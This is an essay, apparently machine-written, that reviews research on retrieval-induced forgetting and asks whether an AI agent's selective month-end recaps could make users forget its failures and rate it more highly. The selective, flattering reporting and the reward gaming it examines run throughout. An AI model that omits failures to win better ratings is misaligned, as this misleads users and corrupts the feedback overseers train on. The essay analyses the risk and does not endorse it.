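# Selective Reminders and Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Users' Recall of Outcomes

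## The question and the basic memory experiment

Retrieval-induced forgetting occurs when recalling some items makes related, unretrieved items harder to recall later than if the person had retrieved nothing. Psychologists mostly study the effect with word lists, but *Retrieval-induced remembering and forgetting* (Bäuml and Kliegl, 2025) also lists text passages and autobiographical memories among the materials that produce it. By 2014, the literature was large enough for a first major meta-analysis, *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval* (Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues, 2014). The effect can also arise in someone who only listens while another person reminisces.

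That last finding raises a question about AI agents that carry out tasks for a user over days or weeks and then report back. Here, a recap is an agent's account to its user of past events, and a selective recap is one that mentions the successes but leaves out the related failures. If a selective recap makes the failures harder to remember, the user may later rate the agent more highly than its record justifies. A developer who trains on such ratings would then be rewarding selective recaps, possibly without anyone intending it.

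Suppose an assistant makes ten travel bookings in a month. Six go well, but the user runs into problems with the other four: a hotel an hour from the meeting, a connection too short to catch, a rental car reserved for the wrong day, and a room with one bed for two colleagues. The assistant also handles the household bills, where most things go right and a few go wrong. At the end of the month, it sends a recap that is true but mentions only the six good bookings. Some time later, the user gives the assistant a score.

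Developers have a reason to want the score that late. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), people shopped with the help of a chatbot trained on immediate ratings. They rated it 3.74 out of 5 on the spot, and 2.65 after the buyers among them learned whether the product met their requirements. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its April 2025 statement on an overly flattering update to ChatGPT, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

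A delayed rating, which the user gives after the outcomes are known, fixes the problem of judging too early. But the shoppers could see the outcome when they gave their second score, while a user who looks back over a month often has to rely on memory alone.

### Three phases and three kinds of item

Psychologists knew well before 1994 that recall gets worse during a memory test, because items recalled early interfere with later ones. They did not know whether this effect lasts beyond the test. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994), in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, left 20 minutes between the initial recall and the final test, and found that it does.

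Their procedure has three phases, which Bäuml and Kliegl illustrate with word pairs. In the study phase, a person reads pairs of a category and a member: fruit–orange, fruit–banana, furniture–chair, furniture–table, weather–storm, weather–rain. In the practice phase, the person sees "fruit–or___" and "furniture–ch___" and has to recall *orange* and *chair*, usually several times. The person does not practice *banana* or *table*, or anything from the weather category. In the test phase, after a pause, the person tries to recall everything.

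This leaves three types of item. *Orange* and *chair* are practiced items. *Banana* and *table* are unpracticed items, from groups in which the person retrieved another item. *Storm* and *rain* are control items, from a group in which the person retrieved nothing.

In the original experiment, 36 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles studied six words in each of eight categories (fruits, trees, drinks, metals and so on), seeing each category-word pair for five seconds. They then practiced three of the six words in four of the categories, retrieving each word three times at widening intervals. After 20 minutes on an unrelated reasoning task, they took a surprise test. Each page had a category name, and the students had 30 seconds to write down every member of that category they had seen.

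| Item type | Word pairs | Travel example | Recall in the first experiment of Anderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | orange, chair | six good bookings | 73.6% |
| Unpracticed | banana, table | four bad bookings | 37.5% |
| Control | storm, rain | household bills | 48.4% |

Retrieving half of the words in a category reduced recall of the other half to 37.5%, from the 48.4% expected without that retrieval. This drop of about 11 points, or more than a fifth, is retrieval-induced forgetting.

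Forgetting of unpracticed words such as *banana* is measured against the control words, which went through the same study phase, wait and test. The only difference is that nobody had retrieved other words from the control words' categories. Comparing *banana* with practiced words such as *orange* gives a larger difference of 36 points, but 25 of those points come from the practiced words' gain from practice, called strengthening, rather than from forgetting. Comparing a person's memory at the test with their memory at the start would not work either, since everything fades with time. Anderson and colleagues also rotated the categories and the halves of categories among the students, so that each word served equally often in every role. Otherwise the result might have meant only that some words are harder than others.

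The travel example needs the same controls. If the user can recall only one of four bad bookings at rating time, that alone does not show that the recap had any effect, because the user may have forgotten the others over the month anyway. We would also need to know how well the user recalls that month's problems with bills, which the recap did not mention. The comparison has to be between failures, because one late fee may be easier to remember than nine payments that went through. An experimenter could not swap good and bad bookings the way one swaps *orange* and *banana*, since a selective recap always picks the successes. The experimenter could instead alternate the domain, giving half the users a recap of the good bookings and the other half a recap of the bills that went smoothly.

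What counts as a group may depend on the heading people are given. The 1994 students had the word "fruit" at the top of the page, whereas a rating form that asks about "your assistant" puts bookings and bills under one heading. If the user's memory search follows that heading, the bills belong to the same group as the good bookings and are no longer a clean control.

A recap could change what a user remembers quite a lot through strengthening alone, without any retrieval-induced forgetting. As an illustration, the recall rates from the table can be applied to the ten bookings, using the control rate for recall without a recap. The user would then recall 2.9 of the six good bookings and 1.9 of the four bad ones, so bad bookings would make up 40% of those recalled. After the selective recap, the user would recall 4.4 good bookings and 1.5 bad ones, and the bad share would fall to 25%. Strengthening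 alone would lower it to 30%, and forgetting alone only to 34%. Real bookings won't follow word-list rates, and reading a recap may strengthen memory less than retrieval does. An experiment without control items couldn't separate the effect of strengthening from that of forgetting.

The 11-point difference could have arisen during the test itself, because the students tended to write down the practiced words first, which might have crowded out the rest. So in a second experiment, with 48 students, Anderson and colleagues gave the first two letters of each word at the test and controlled the order. Even when tested before the practiced words, unpracticed words that were typical of their category, such as *banana*, were recalled less often than control words in the same position (77.8% against 85.4%). So at least part of the deficit arose during practice. Less typical members, such as *tungsten*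 among the metals, showed no deficit in this experiment or in a third with 64 students. The words most closely tied to their category lost the most, which bears on a dispute over whether retrieval suppresses competing memories (inhibition) or strengthened memories interfere at the test (blocking).

### Lost, hard to reach, or never known

Saying that the user "forgot" the hotel could mean that the memory is gone, or that it is still there but nothing prompts it. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, drew this distinction and tested it on 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The students heard lists of words grouped by category. Half of them then wrote down what they could remember on blank lines, while the other half had the category names printed on the sheet. Both halves had learned the words under identical conditions,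 so they must have had the same amount in memory when the test began, but the students given category names recalled more. With a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the names raised recall by 126%. Students who had started with blank lines also recalled more, on nearly every list, when they got the names for a second try, which shows that many of the words they had missed were still in memory.

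Retrieval-induced forgetting seems to be at least partly this second kind of problem, where the memory is hard to reach. The first two experiments of Anderson and colleagues were identical up to the test. Students recalled 52% of all words when given only the category name, and 76% when given two letters as well. The deficit for the unpracticed words shrank from 11 points to about 4 and was no longer statistically reliable. This comparison is between different groups of students, and recall of the typical words was close to its ceiling in the second experiment, so I would not rely on it heavily.

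Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) add that the forgetting can last as long as a week but disappears if people occasionally see the unpracticed items during practice.

In the travel example, the wording of the rating form therefore matters. A user who doesn't recall the hotel when asked "How did your assistant do this month?" may remember it at once if the form names it, or if a card statement shows the extra taxi. A selective recap should be most likely to bias the score when the form asks only the general question.

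A recap can't weaken the user's memory of a failure they never learned of. Suppose the assistant had also paid twice the going price for a train ticket, and the user never compared prices. Leaving the ticket out of the recap would keep the user unaware that the assistant had overpaid.

Such failures may be common in agents' work. In one experiment in *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model acted as a service agent for simulated airline and retail customers, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The customers could not see the database that stored the results of their requests. A second program judged from the end of each conversation whether the customer was satisfied. Of its 34 positive verdicts, 20 came after tasks that the agent had failed. The program had judged these customers correctly, because they did thank the agent after errors they could not notice, such as a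 wrong payment method or a missed detail. On the airline tasks, the program gave a positive verdict after 30% of the failures and only 6% of the successes. Human customers can't see the database either, though they might check more carefully than simulated ones.

A failure can be a case of retrieval-induced forgetting only if the user knew about it and later could not recall it. A reminder may be enough for the user to recall the hotel, but someone has to find out about the train ticket and tell the user. An experiment that only compared ratings after full and selective recaps would not separate forgetting from never having known, because users can both recall and learn about failures from a full recap. The experimenter would first have to confirm that the users knew about every failure.

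### The chain from recap to reward

For a selective recap to earn an agent better training feedback by way of retrieval-induced forgetting, six conditions have to hold together.

1. **The recap omits the failures.** It also has to mention successes closely enough related to them to compete in memory. Even a brief mention of the four bad bookings would put them in front of the user again, and re-exposure during practice is what removed the forgetting for Storm and colleagues.

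2. **The user retrieves the successes.** The students in 1994 had to produce *orange* from two letters. A recap hands over the answer, so the user has to do some silent recalling while reading (concurrent retrieval). Merely seeing the good bookings again (restudy) may not do it.

3. **The failures become harder to recall.** That means harder than comparable failures in an area the recap left alone. A missed connection is also a more vivid thing to remember than a word on a list, and it may resist.

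4. **The effect lasts until the rating.** Two intervals matter here: the recap lag, from the events to the recap, and the rating delay, from the recap to the rating. A long rating delay gives the forgetting time to wear off. A long recap lag may be worse for the hypothesis, since Bäuml and Kliegl report that selective retrieval which starts between 20 minutes and a few days after study tends to improve recall of the unpracticed items. For the earliest bookings of the month, the recap comes weeks later.

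5. **The rating depends on recall.** Some judgments are memory-based, which is to say that people build them from whatever they can recall when asked. Others are on-line judgments, which people form and update as events happen. A user who decided in the taxi that the assistant was careless may keep that opinion long after forgetting the taxi.

6. **Training rewards the result.** The developer has to train on these ratings, and the training has to credit the higher score to the recap rather than to the bookings themselves.

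The recap may raise the score even if one step in the chain fails. Reading about the six good bookings might cause no forgetting but still refresh the user's memory of them, while memories of the four bad ones fade at the ordinary rate. But if the user settled on an opinion as the bookings went wrong, strengthening or forgetting memories of the bookings later would change that opinion little.

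## Why recalling some memories weakens others, and which memories resist

Psychologists agree that practicing *orange* makes *banana* harder to recall, but they disagree about why. The reason matters in the travel example because better questions on the rating form could undo forgetting that starts while the user fills it in, but may come too late to prevent forgetting that starts while the user reads the recap.

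### Three explanations

According to the inhibition account, the forgetting starts during practice. The cue "fruit–or___" brings several fruits to mind, and *banana* competes with *orange*. To recall *orange*, the person suppresses the memory of *banana*, which stays weaker afterwards. If this is right, the person should have trouble with *banana* at the test even when the cues are unrelated to fruit, and even when they only have to recognize the word. The amount of forgetting should not depend on how much stronger *orange* has become. Words that come to mind easily should suffer most, because a word that doesn't compete needs no suppression.

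According to the blocking account, practice leaves *banana* as it was and only strengthens the link between "fruit" and *orange*. The trouble starts at the test, when "fruit" keeps bringing up *orange*. The Psychonomic Society's *Is iron stronger than copper?*, an article by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, describes a computer model of this process called SAM (Search of Associative Memory). In SAM, a person searches memory repeatedly, and the chance that a search lands on a given item depends on the item's relative strength. In simplified form:

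*chance of landing on an item = strength of that item ÷ total strength of all items linked to the cue*

Suppose someone has studied six fruits, each with a strength of 1. Each search has a one-in-six chance of finding *banana*. If practice triples the strength of three other fruits, the total rises from 6 to 12, and the chance of finding *banana* falls to one in twelve, although its strength is still 1. Blocking therefore predicts more forgetting when practice strengthens the other fruits more, and little or none when the cue leads straight to *banana* without going through "fruit".

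Jonker, Seli and MacLeod (2013), in *Putting Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Context*, proposed an explanation that doesn't involve suppression. People remember things better when they return, even just in their minds, to the context in which they learned them. In their account, searching memory for *orange* is a different kind of task from studying word pairs, so it shifts the person's mental context. "Fruit" then belongs to both the study phase and the practice phase, while "weather" belongs only to the study phase. At the test, "weather" takes the person back to the study phase, where they saw *storm* and *rain*, but "fruit" takes them back to the more recent practice phase, and they fail to recall *banana* because they never saw it there.

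On this context account, forgetting should occur only if the context changes between study and practice, and if the test brings back the practice context for the practiced categories. In the travel example, a question about the assistant might remind the user of the evening they read the recap, when they should be thinking of the trips themselves.

### How large the effect is

Murayama and colleagues ran their meta-analysis mainly to test inhibition against competing explanations. It covers 512 separate samples from 143 papers published before August 2012. The average effect size (Hedges' g) was 0.35, which is small to medium and means that people's recall of unpracticed items was about a third of a standard deviation below their recall of control items. Among the 221 samples with usable percentages, the average gap was 8.5 percentage points.

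The effect varied a lot between samples, and about 63% of that variation reflected something other than chance. One of the biggest factors was the order of recall at the test. When people could recall words in any order, and so could start with the practiced ones, the effect was 0.50, or about 11 percentage points. When the experimenters controlled the order, it was 0.22, or between 4 and 5 points. So perhaps half of the usual effect arises during the test itself.

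A rating form doesn't control the order in which a user thinks of bookings, so the larger figure is more relevant for predicting what the user will remember. The smaller one is still better for finding out what happened during practice.

| Type of study | Samples | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 512 | 0.35 | 0.32 to 0.38 |
| Recall order not controlled | 256 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
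| Recall order controlled | 280 | 0.22 | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| Novel cue | 67 | 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Recognition test | 58 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.39 |
| Practice cues with no possible answer | 11 | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Typical category members, order controlled | 4 | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.78 |
| Less typical members, order controlled | 4 | 0.00 | −0.37 to 0.39 |
| Autobiographical memories | 19 | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.54 |

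Most of these experiments used word lists, but the groups did not have to be natural categories like fruit. In 175 samples, people learned the groups during the experiment, and the effect was about the same size (0.33). In one such experiment, people read about two burglaries, and the objects in one homeowner's house formed a group. "Things my assistant booked in May" could work as a group in the same way.

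Murayama and colleagues also calculated that it would take 56,111 unpublished studies that found no effect to make the overall average statistically nonsignificant. Selective publication is therefore very unlikely to have produced the effect, though it could have inflated its size.

### Novel cues, recognition and strengthening

Anderson and Spellman (1995) devised a test that avoids blocking. As Bäuml and Kliegl describe it, people study *banana* under "fruit" and practice *orange*, but then try to recall *banana* from a new cue, "yellow". *Orange* has no particular link to "yellow", so it shouldn't block *banana*. If people still have trouble recalling *banana*, the memory itself has probably become weaker.

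Anderson and Spellman also used a version without new cues. People studied *blood* and *tomato* under "red", and *radish* and *cracker* under "food", then practiced *blood*. Radishes are also red, so *radish* might compete with *blood* even though nobody had studied it under "red". People did forget *radish*, even though they had to recall it under "food", a category in which they had practiced nothing.

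Across 67 samples with cues of either kind, the effect was 0.16, small but reliable. Critics object that people who see "yellow" may silently think "fruit", so that *orange* still interferes with recall. When Weller and colleagues (2013) told people to silently think of the category, the forgetting disappeared. Doing so therefore seems to hide the effect rather than produce it, perhaps because two cues help recall more than one.

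The evidence in *Less we forget* (Jonker, Seli and MacLeod, 2012) against the idea that practice weakens other memories is harder to dismiss. People studied birds that were all either birds of prey or pets, but weren't told about the two kinds. They practiced only one kind and then had trouble recalling the other when the cue was "bird". The trouble disappeared when the test named the kind. If practice had weakened the memories of the birds themselves, a better cue should not have removed the trouble.

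Recognition tests give inhibition stronger support. Someone who sees the word *banana* and has to say whether it was on the list doesn't need to search through the fruits, so *orange* has little chance to block it. Yet the effect on recognition was still 0.32 across 58 samples. Veling and van Knippenberg (2004) even found it in a task that didn't require remembering the list. People deciding whether a string of letters was a word were slower for unpracticed words than for control words. Verde and Perfect (2011) replied that recognition can also involve a deliberate search for details of the study phase, and that this search causes the forgetting. Blocking may therefore play some part in recognition too.

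Murayama and colleagues compared how much practice improved recall of the practiced items in each sample with how much people forgot of the other items. Across the 173 samples with suitable data, more strengthening went with more forgetting, as blocking predicts, but only because of the experiments that let people recall items in any order. In the 52 samples with a controlled order, the relationship was close to zero.

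Other researchers had looked for the same relationship across the people within an experiment and usually found none. Raaijmakers (2016), in *On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting*, tested whether a blocking model would produce one by simulating 10,000 experiments with SAM, which contains no inhibition. The simulated people showed ordinary retrieval-induced forgetting, recalling 54% of unpracticed items and 64% of control items. But the correlation between their recall of practiced and unpracticed items was also close to zero. Experiments record only whether a person recalled each word, and this measure is too coarse to reveal the link.

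The lack of a correlation across people is therefore not evidence against blocking. The comparison between whole samples still provides some evidence, because each sample averages over many people and words, which probably makes it less affected by this problem.

A better argument against blocking comes from experiments in which retrieval practice can't succeed. People get cues such as "fruit–wo___", which no fruit fits. They retrieve nothing, so practice strengthens little or nothing that could later block *banana*. They still forget *banana*, and in experiments with a controlled order, they forget it about as much as after ordinary practice.

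The inhibition account also has problems. If suppressing memories requires mental control, people with weaker control should show less retrieval-induced forgetting. Researchers often assume that young children and older adults have weaker control, but Murayama and colleagues found nearly normal forgetting in both groups. Most of their samples may not have been young or old enough, because Aslan and Bäuml (2010, 2012) found that the effect disappears in kindergartners and in people aged 75 and over.

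### The case for context

Restudying *orange*, without having to retrieve it, usually doesn't make *banana* harder to recall. Supporters of inhibition often cite this finding and say it occurs because nothing competes during restudy. Jonker and colleagues suggested instead that restudy fails to change the context, so they changed it themselves. Between study and restudy, 30 students spent a minute imagining their parents' house and sketching its layout. These students did forget unpracticed words. In a repeat of the experiment, 30 other students recalled 54% of the unpracticed words and 63% of the control words.

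Other students went through the same steps but spent three minutes before the test answering questions about the start of the session, which the experimenters had marked by playing the *Star Wars* theme. The questions were meant to bring back the study context, and the gap disappeared. In the repeat of this experiment, students recalled 56% of unpracticed words and 57% of control words.

The most informative experiment used ordinary retrieval practice with 164 students. They saw each category with one short video during study and a different one during practice, such as a fire truck racing down a street and then a kitchen. Students who saw the practice video again at the test forgot unpracticed words as usual, but those who saw the study video did not show reliable forgetting. The study video improved recall only for the unpracticed words. If suppression had weakened the memories of those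 words, it is difficult to see how replaying a video could repair them.

In *Explaining retrieval-induced forgetting*, Buchli, Storm and Bjork (2016) tried to reproduce the restudy result on a larger scale. In three experiments with 776 students, retrieval practice lowered recall of unpracticed words by six or seven points. Restudy did not, even after students had described a vacation or sketched a house. The 388 students in these conditions recalled 69% of the unpracticed words and 68% of the control words. When Buchli and colleagues added the 60 students from the original experiments, the combined data were still about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did.

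The procedures differed in ways that might matter. Students in the original experiments read the restudied pairs aloud and were tested on one category at a time. They therefore kept encountering practiced words before recalling all the unpracticed ones, which may have kept them thinking about the practice phase.

Rupprecht and Bäuml (2017) found in *Retrieval-induced versus context-induced forgetting* that restudy after a change of context impaired recall, as Jonker and colleagues had reported, but not recognition. Retrieval practice impaired both. A change of context can apparently cause forgetting under some conditions, but it doesn't reproduce all the effects of retrieval.

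Two other findings make it unlikely that context is the whole explanation. In 28 of the samples in the meta-analysis, people spent the practice phase coming up with new fruits that were not on the list. At the test they knew that none of the words they needed came from that phase, so they had no reason to search there, but they still showed a forgetting effect of 0.29. Buchli and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were told to forget a list before practice began. If context explained the effect, this instruction should have increased the forgetting, because it changes the mental context, but it eliminated the forgetting instead.

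None of this explains away the video experiment. Maxcey and colleagues (2021) also concluded that mentally returning to an earlier context plays a role, although testing people in a different room did not by itself remove the forgetting. Dates and places could therefore help the assistant's user. A rating form that shows the month's calendar might remind the user of the trips, and so of the room with one bed, without mentioning the room.

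### Inhibition and blocking together

In *Retrieval-induced forgetting in item recognition*, Rupprecht and Bäuml (2016) argued for a two-factor account, in which inhibition weakens *banana* during practice and blocking makes it harder to reach at the test. Both can cause forgetting when the only cue is "fruit", but when the test shows the word *banana*, blocking has little effect, so any remaining forgetting should come from inhibition.

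To separate the effects of strengthening and competition, Rupprecht and Bäuml used practice tasks that strengthen the link between an item and its category without making other items compete. In one task, people who had studied *ball* under "round" saw *ball* and had to recall "round". In the other two, they saw the pair again and either rated how pleasant the item was or pictured it. All three tasks caused forgetting of related words on a final recall test, as ordinary retrieval practice did, but only ordinary retrieval practice caused forgetting on a recognition test.

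Inhibition alone can't explain the forgetting after tasks without competition, and blocking alone can't explain why ordinary retrieval practice differed from the other tasks in recognition. The two-factor account also fits the meta-analysis, which found an effect of 0.47 when the test gave only the category name and 0.27 when it added the beginning of the word. It has the best support of the available explanations, although it would have to include context to explain the video experiment. Jonker and colleagues accept that more than one mechanism may be involved.

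If the two-factor account is right, a general question allows two kinds of forgetting, and a better rating form can prevent only one. Asking "How was the hotel near the airport?" would stop memories of the good bookings from blocking the memory of the bad one. But if the user had suppressed the memory of the hotel while thinking about the good bookings, some details might still be harder to recall.

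### What protects a memory

Memories resist being forgotten when they are closely connected to the ones a person practices. Anderson, Green and McCulloch (2000) had people look for similarities between the words they would practice and the words they would not, and Bäuml and Kliegl report that the forgetting disappeared. It remained when people looked only for similarities among the unpracticed words, so the connection between the two sets seems to matter. When *orange* reminds a person of *banana*, there is less need to suppress *banana*.

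Chan (2009) found the same with texts. People read a passage with its sentences either in normal order or scrambled, and then answered questions about part of it. This impaired their memory for the rest of the passage only when the sentences were scrambled. Murayama and colleagues pooled seven samples for each type of text from experiments that controlled the order of recall. The forgetting effect was 0.25 for poorly connected texts and 0.01 for well-connected ones.

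A real trip is more like a coherent text than a word list. If the assistant booked a good flight to Denver and a bad hotel there, a recap that praises the flight may well remind the user of the hotel. A selective recap should do more harm when the successes and failures come from different trips. The ten bookings in the example would then be a loose list, linked only by the assistant that made them.

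Noticing what makes an item different can also protect it. Smith and Hunt (2000) asked people to name differences among the members of a category, and this reduced or eliminated the forgetting. They argued that items compete only if they are similar enough. By that argument, a slightly noisy hotel stay would compete with six uneventful ones, but a stay that ended with a fire alarm at three in the morning would compete less because it has little in common with them.

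Connections between memories and distinctive details both protect a memory, although the two findings seem to conflict. A connection lets one memory lead to another, while a distinctive detail keeps them from being confused. Both reduce the competition between memories that a person would otherwise have to resolve.

Mood during practice also matters. Bäuml and Kuhbandner (2007) showed people either neutral or unpleasant pictures just before retrieval practice. Practice improved recall of the practiced words in both groups, but only people in a neutral mood forgot the unpracticed ones. One explanation is that a negative mood makes people concentrate on individual items, so related items compete less. The result is another difficulty for the context account, because a sudden change of mood should also change the mental context and increase forgetting.

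In the travel example, this protection depends on the user's mood while reading the recap, not on how furious they were at the airport two weeks earlier. A list of six successes is unlikely to put anyone in a bad mood, so a selective recap probably wouldn't trigger the protection. It might if the user is still angry when reading it, or gets annoyed because it leaves out the hotel.

Román and colleagues (2009) gave people a second task during retrieval practice. Practice still improved their memory of the practiced words, but it no longer made them forget the others. This supports the idea that suppression takes mental effort. It also counts against blocking as the only cause, because the practiced words became stronger without making the others harder to recall. In a later experiment by Ortega and colleagues (2012), a moderately demanding second task removed the forgetting in older adults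 but not in younger ones, so the task probably has to be demanding for the person doing it.

A user who skims the recap during a meeting may therefore remember the good bookings better without remembering the bad ones any worse. Better memory of the good bookings could still be enough to raise the rating.

### Upsetting failures

A user who misses a flight loses money and sleep, so the memory probably fades less easily than the word *banana*. But personal memories in general are still susceptible to retrieval-induced forgetting. In the meta-analysis, the average effect for autobiographical memories was 0.40, and it was about the same (0.39) in the five samples with a controlled order of recall. Murayama and colleagues did not separate upsetting memories from pleasant or neutral ones, so we can't tell from this average whether a bad experience resists forgetting more than an ordinary one.

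Storm and Jobe (2012), one of the papers in the meta-analysis, reported that people who show more retrieval-induced forgetting are also more likely to fail to recall negative events from their own lives. This suggests that inhibition can affect unpleasant memories. But the finding is a correlation across people, so it doesn't show that recalling good events made anyone forget bad ones.

The theories don't give a simple answer either. If people suppress only memories that compete with the one they are recalling, the missed flight should be especially likely to be suppressed, since it probably comes to mind whenever the user thinks about travel. When experimenters controlled the order of recall, the meta-analysis found an effect of 0.49 for typical members of a category and none for less typical ones, but this evidence is thin, with only four samples. However, Jakab and Raaijmakers (2009) strengthened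 some words by showing them more often during study, and people did not forget these words any more than the others.

Anderson and Levy have suggested why the strongest memories might resist retrieval-induced forgetting. The more a memory competes with the one being recalled, the more it needs to be suppressed, but the harder it is to suppress. If they are right, the forgetting could be greatest for memories of medium strength.

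The missed flight has several other features that help it resist forgetting. It differs from the other bookings, and it connects to everything that followed, such as the rebooking, the late arrival and the apology to the client. The user also spent hours dealing with it, and in word-list experiments longer study is associated with less forgetting. Most importantly, the user has probably told several people about it. Each retelling is retrieval practice, so the missed flight may no longer be an unpracticed item when the recap arrives.

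A slightly overpriced hotel has none of this. Suppose the user noticed when paying that similar hotels were $15 cheaper, then thought no more about it. Such a weak memory may not compete when the user reads about the good bookings, so inhibition would have little to suppress. Memories of the good bookings could still block it when the user gives a rating. For less typical words, Murayama and colleagues found an effect of 0.30 when people could recall words in any order, and zero when they could not.

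The SAM formula can illustrate why blocking alone would barely affect a strong memory but make a weak one noticeably easier to miss. Suppose the missed flight is one of the four bad bookings and has a strength of 5, while the overpriced hotel and the other eight bookings each have a strength of 1. The recap doubles the strength of the six good bookings. If the user searches memory ten times while filling in the form, the chance of landing on the missed flight at least once falls only from 99% to 94%, while the chance for the overpriced hotel falls from 52% to 40%. These strengths are invented, and the calculation leaves out inhibition and assumes that the user recalls every item the search lands on.

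The failures most at risk from both mechanisms may lie between these two. The room with one bed for two colleagues was annoying enough that it might come to mind while the user reads about a good hotel, but perhaps not bad enough to become a story the user tells others. A selective recap would then hide a series of moderate failures better than a single disaster. This is a prediction from experiments with word lists, since no experiment described here has compared failures of different severity in this way. To test it, an experimenter would have to ask users, before they read the recap, how upsetting each failure was and how often they had talked about it.

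## How forgetting passes from a speaker to a listener

In the experiments described so far, the people who forgot *banana* had retrieved *orange* themselves. In the travel example, however, the assistant recounts the good bookings and the user only follows along, like someone hearing a friend talk about a vacation they took together.

Cuc, Koppel and Hirst (2007) showed in *Silence Is Not Golden* that such listeners can forget too, and named the effect socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting. They concluded that a politician who wants an audience to forget the claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq would do better to discuss every other justification for the war than to avoid the subject altogether. Similarly, a recap that praises the other bookings should make a user forget more about the bad hotel than a recap that doesn't mention travel.

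### Word pairs, a story and a conversation

For their first experiment, Cuc and colleagues divided 76 people into pairs. Both partners studied the full list of word pairs that Anderson and colleagues had used in 1994. Then one partner, the speaker, completed cues such as "fruit–or___" aloud, three times for each practiced word, while the listener rated every answer on a scale from 1 to 7. After talking about a movie for five minutes, each partner wrote down the words they remembered under each category name.

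Half of the listeners rated how accurate the answers were, and the other half rated their "smoothness and fluidity". The listeners who judged accuracy later recalled fewer unpracticed words than control words, by 0.43 standard deviations, and the amount they forgot did not differ reliably from the amount the speakers forgot. The listeners who judged fluency showed no reliable forgetting, although their speakers did.

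The second experiment used a 503-word story about a boy's day. Episodes, such as the walk to school, replaced categories like fruit, and events within them, such as picking up Jane, replaced words like *orange*. Speakers completed fragments of some events from half of the episodes, and all the listeners judged the accuracy of the speakers' answers. About 20 minutes later, the listeners recalled fewer of the unmentioned events from those episodes than of the events from the other episodes. The gap was 0.68 standard deviations.

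In the third experiment, 20 pairs retold a longer version of the story together, and nobody told them what to listen for. Cuc and colleagues recorded the conversations and then sorted the events. An event was unpracticed for a listener if neither person had mentioned it but the partner alone had mentioned something else from the same episode, and it was a control event if neither person had mentioned the episode at all. Listeners again recalled fewer unpracticed events than control events, with a gap of 1.26 standard deviations.

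People chose what to mention in these conversations, so the unpracticed events might have been harder to remember from the start. To check, Cuc and colleagues counted how often each event came up across all the conversations. The unpracticed events came up slightly more often than the control events (49% against 42% of the time), so they were no less memorable by this measure.

A free conversation resembles an ordinary recap more than a list of word fragments does. But Cuc and colleagues suspected that asking two people to recount a story they had both studied encouraged them to check each other's accuracy, and expected less forgetting in conversations where people mainly want to be entertained.

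### Retrieving along with the speaker

The difference between the two groups of listeners suggests that hearing the practiced words is not enough to cause forgetting, since both groups heard the speaker complete the same kinds of cues at the same pace. To judge whether *orange* is correct, a listener has to search their own memory of the list, as the speaker does, but they can judge whether the speaker said it smoothly without remembering the list. Cuc and colleagues therefore concluded that listeners forget when they silently retrieve the same items as the speaker, a process called concurrent retrieval.

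Another possibility is that the listeners who judged fluency paid less attention to the words. The practiced words would then have gained less strength and been less able to block the others at the test. There is weak evidence for this, since speakers recalled the practiced words slightly better than listeners who judged fluency did, but not better than those who judged accuracy.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Cognitive Neural Mechanisms of Socially Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting*, compared concurrent retrieval with restudy, which also strengthens memory for the words. Each of 28 university students in China went through three versions of the practice phase. In one, they silently retrieved the words themselves. In another, they watched answers appear on a screen from a partner who was working with the experimenters, and judged whether each word had been on the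 list. In the third, they studied the words again.

Restudy improved recall of the practiced words by 10 to 32 percentage points (95% confidence interval), but the students remembered the unpracticed related words as well as the control words. They recalled 7 to 25 points fewer related words than control words after watching the partner's answers, and 19 to 39 points fewer after retrieving the practiced words themselves. Strengthening by itself was therefore not enough to cause forgetting here. The comparison isn't perfect, because watching the partner improved recall of the practiced words by 25 to 42 points, so it may have strengthened them more than restudy did.

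Chen and colleagues also recorded the students' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers associate one signal, the P2, with retrieval. It is a positive wave about a quarter of a second after a word appears. The P2 was larger when students watched the partner than when they restudied, as expected if they were retrieving silently. But it was not reliably larger when students retrieved the words themselves than when they restudied, and that difference should have been the clearest. The FN400, a later signal associated with competition between memories, differed between individual retrieval and restudy, but not between watching and restudy. The recall results are therefore better evidence for concurrent retrieval than the brain recordings are. Chen and colleagues prefer the inhibition account but acknowledge that neither kind of data can rule out interference between memories.

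The user in the travel example probably won't rate a recap for accuracy, but they may still compare it with what they remember, particularly if it describes trips they took. *Socially-Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in the Presence of Others* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2014 finding by Koppel and Storm that most listeners retrieved memories along with a speaker even when nobody had asked them to monitor anything.

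### How a listener's forgetting differs from a speaker's

Even if listeners retrieve silently, they may not suppress competing memories as speakers do. Abel and Bäuml (2020) gave two reasons. First, rating someone's answers is a second task, and a second task during practice can prevent forgetting in people who retrieve on their own. Second, listeners may wait until the speaker says *orange* and then decide whether it sounds familiar, which is easier than searching for it themselves and keeps *banana* from competing.

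Blocking could still occur in both cases, so Abel and Bäuml varied the test. If listeners forget only because of blocking, they should forget as much as speakers when the cue is "fruit", but not on a recognition test.

Four experiments used pairs of people. In the first, 40 speakers tried to recall each practiced word aloud twice, while 40 listeners judged their accuracy. The speakers were right about nine times in ten. At the test, everyone worked alone and had 48 seconds per category to write down the words.

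Listeners recalled 82.9% of the practiced words, 49.1% of the unpracticed words and 60.1% of the control words. For speakers, the figures were 83.6%, 46.0% and 57.4%. Compared with the control words, both groups' recall was about 11 percentage points lower for the unpracticed words, and listeners gained almost as much as speakers on the practiced words.

The test in the second experiment added each word's first letter and put the unpracticed words before the practiced ones. Speakers and listeners lost an average of 9.8 points, with no reliable difference between the roles. Listeners' forgetting therefore doesn't depend on their writing down the practiced words first.

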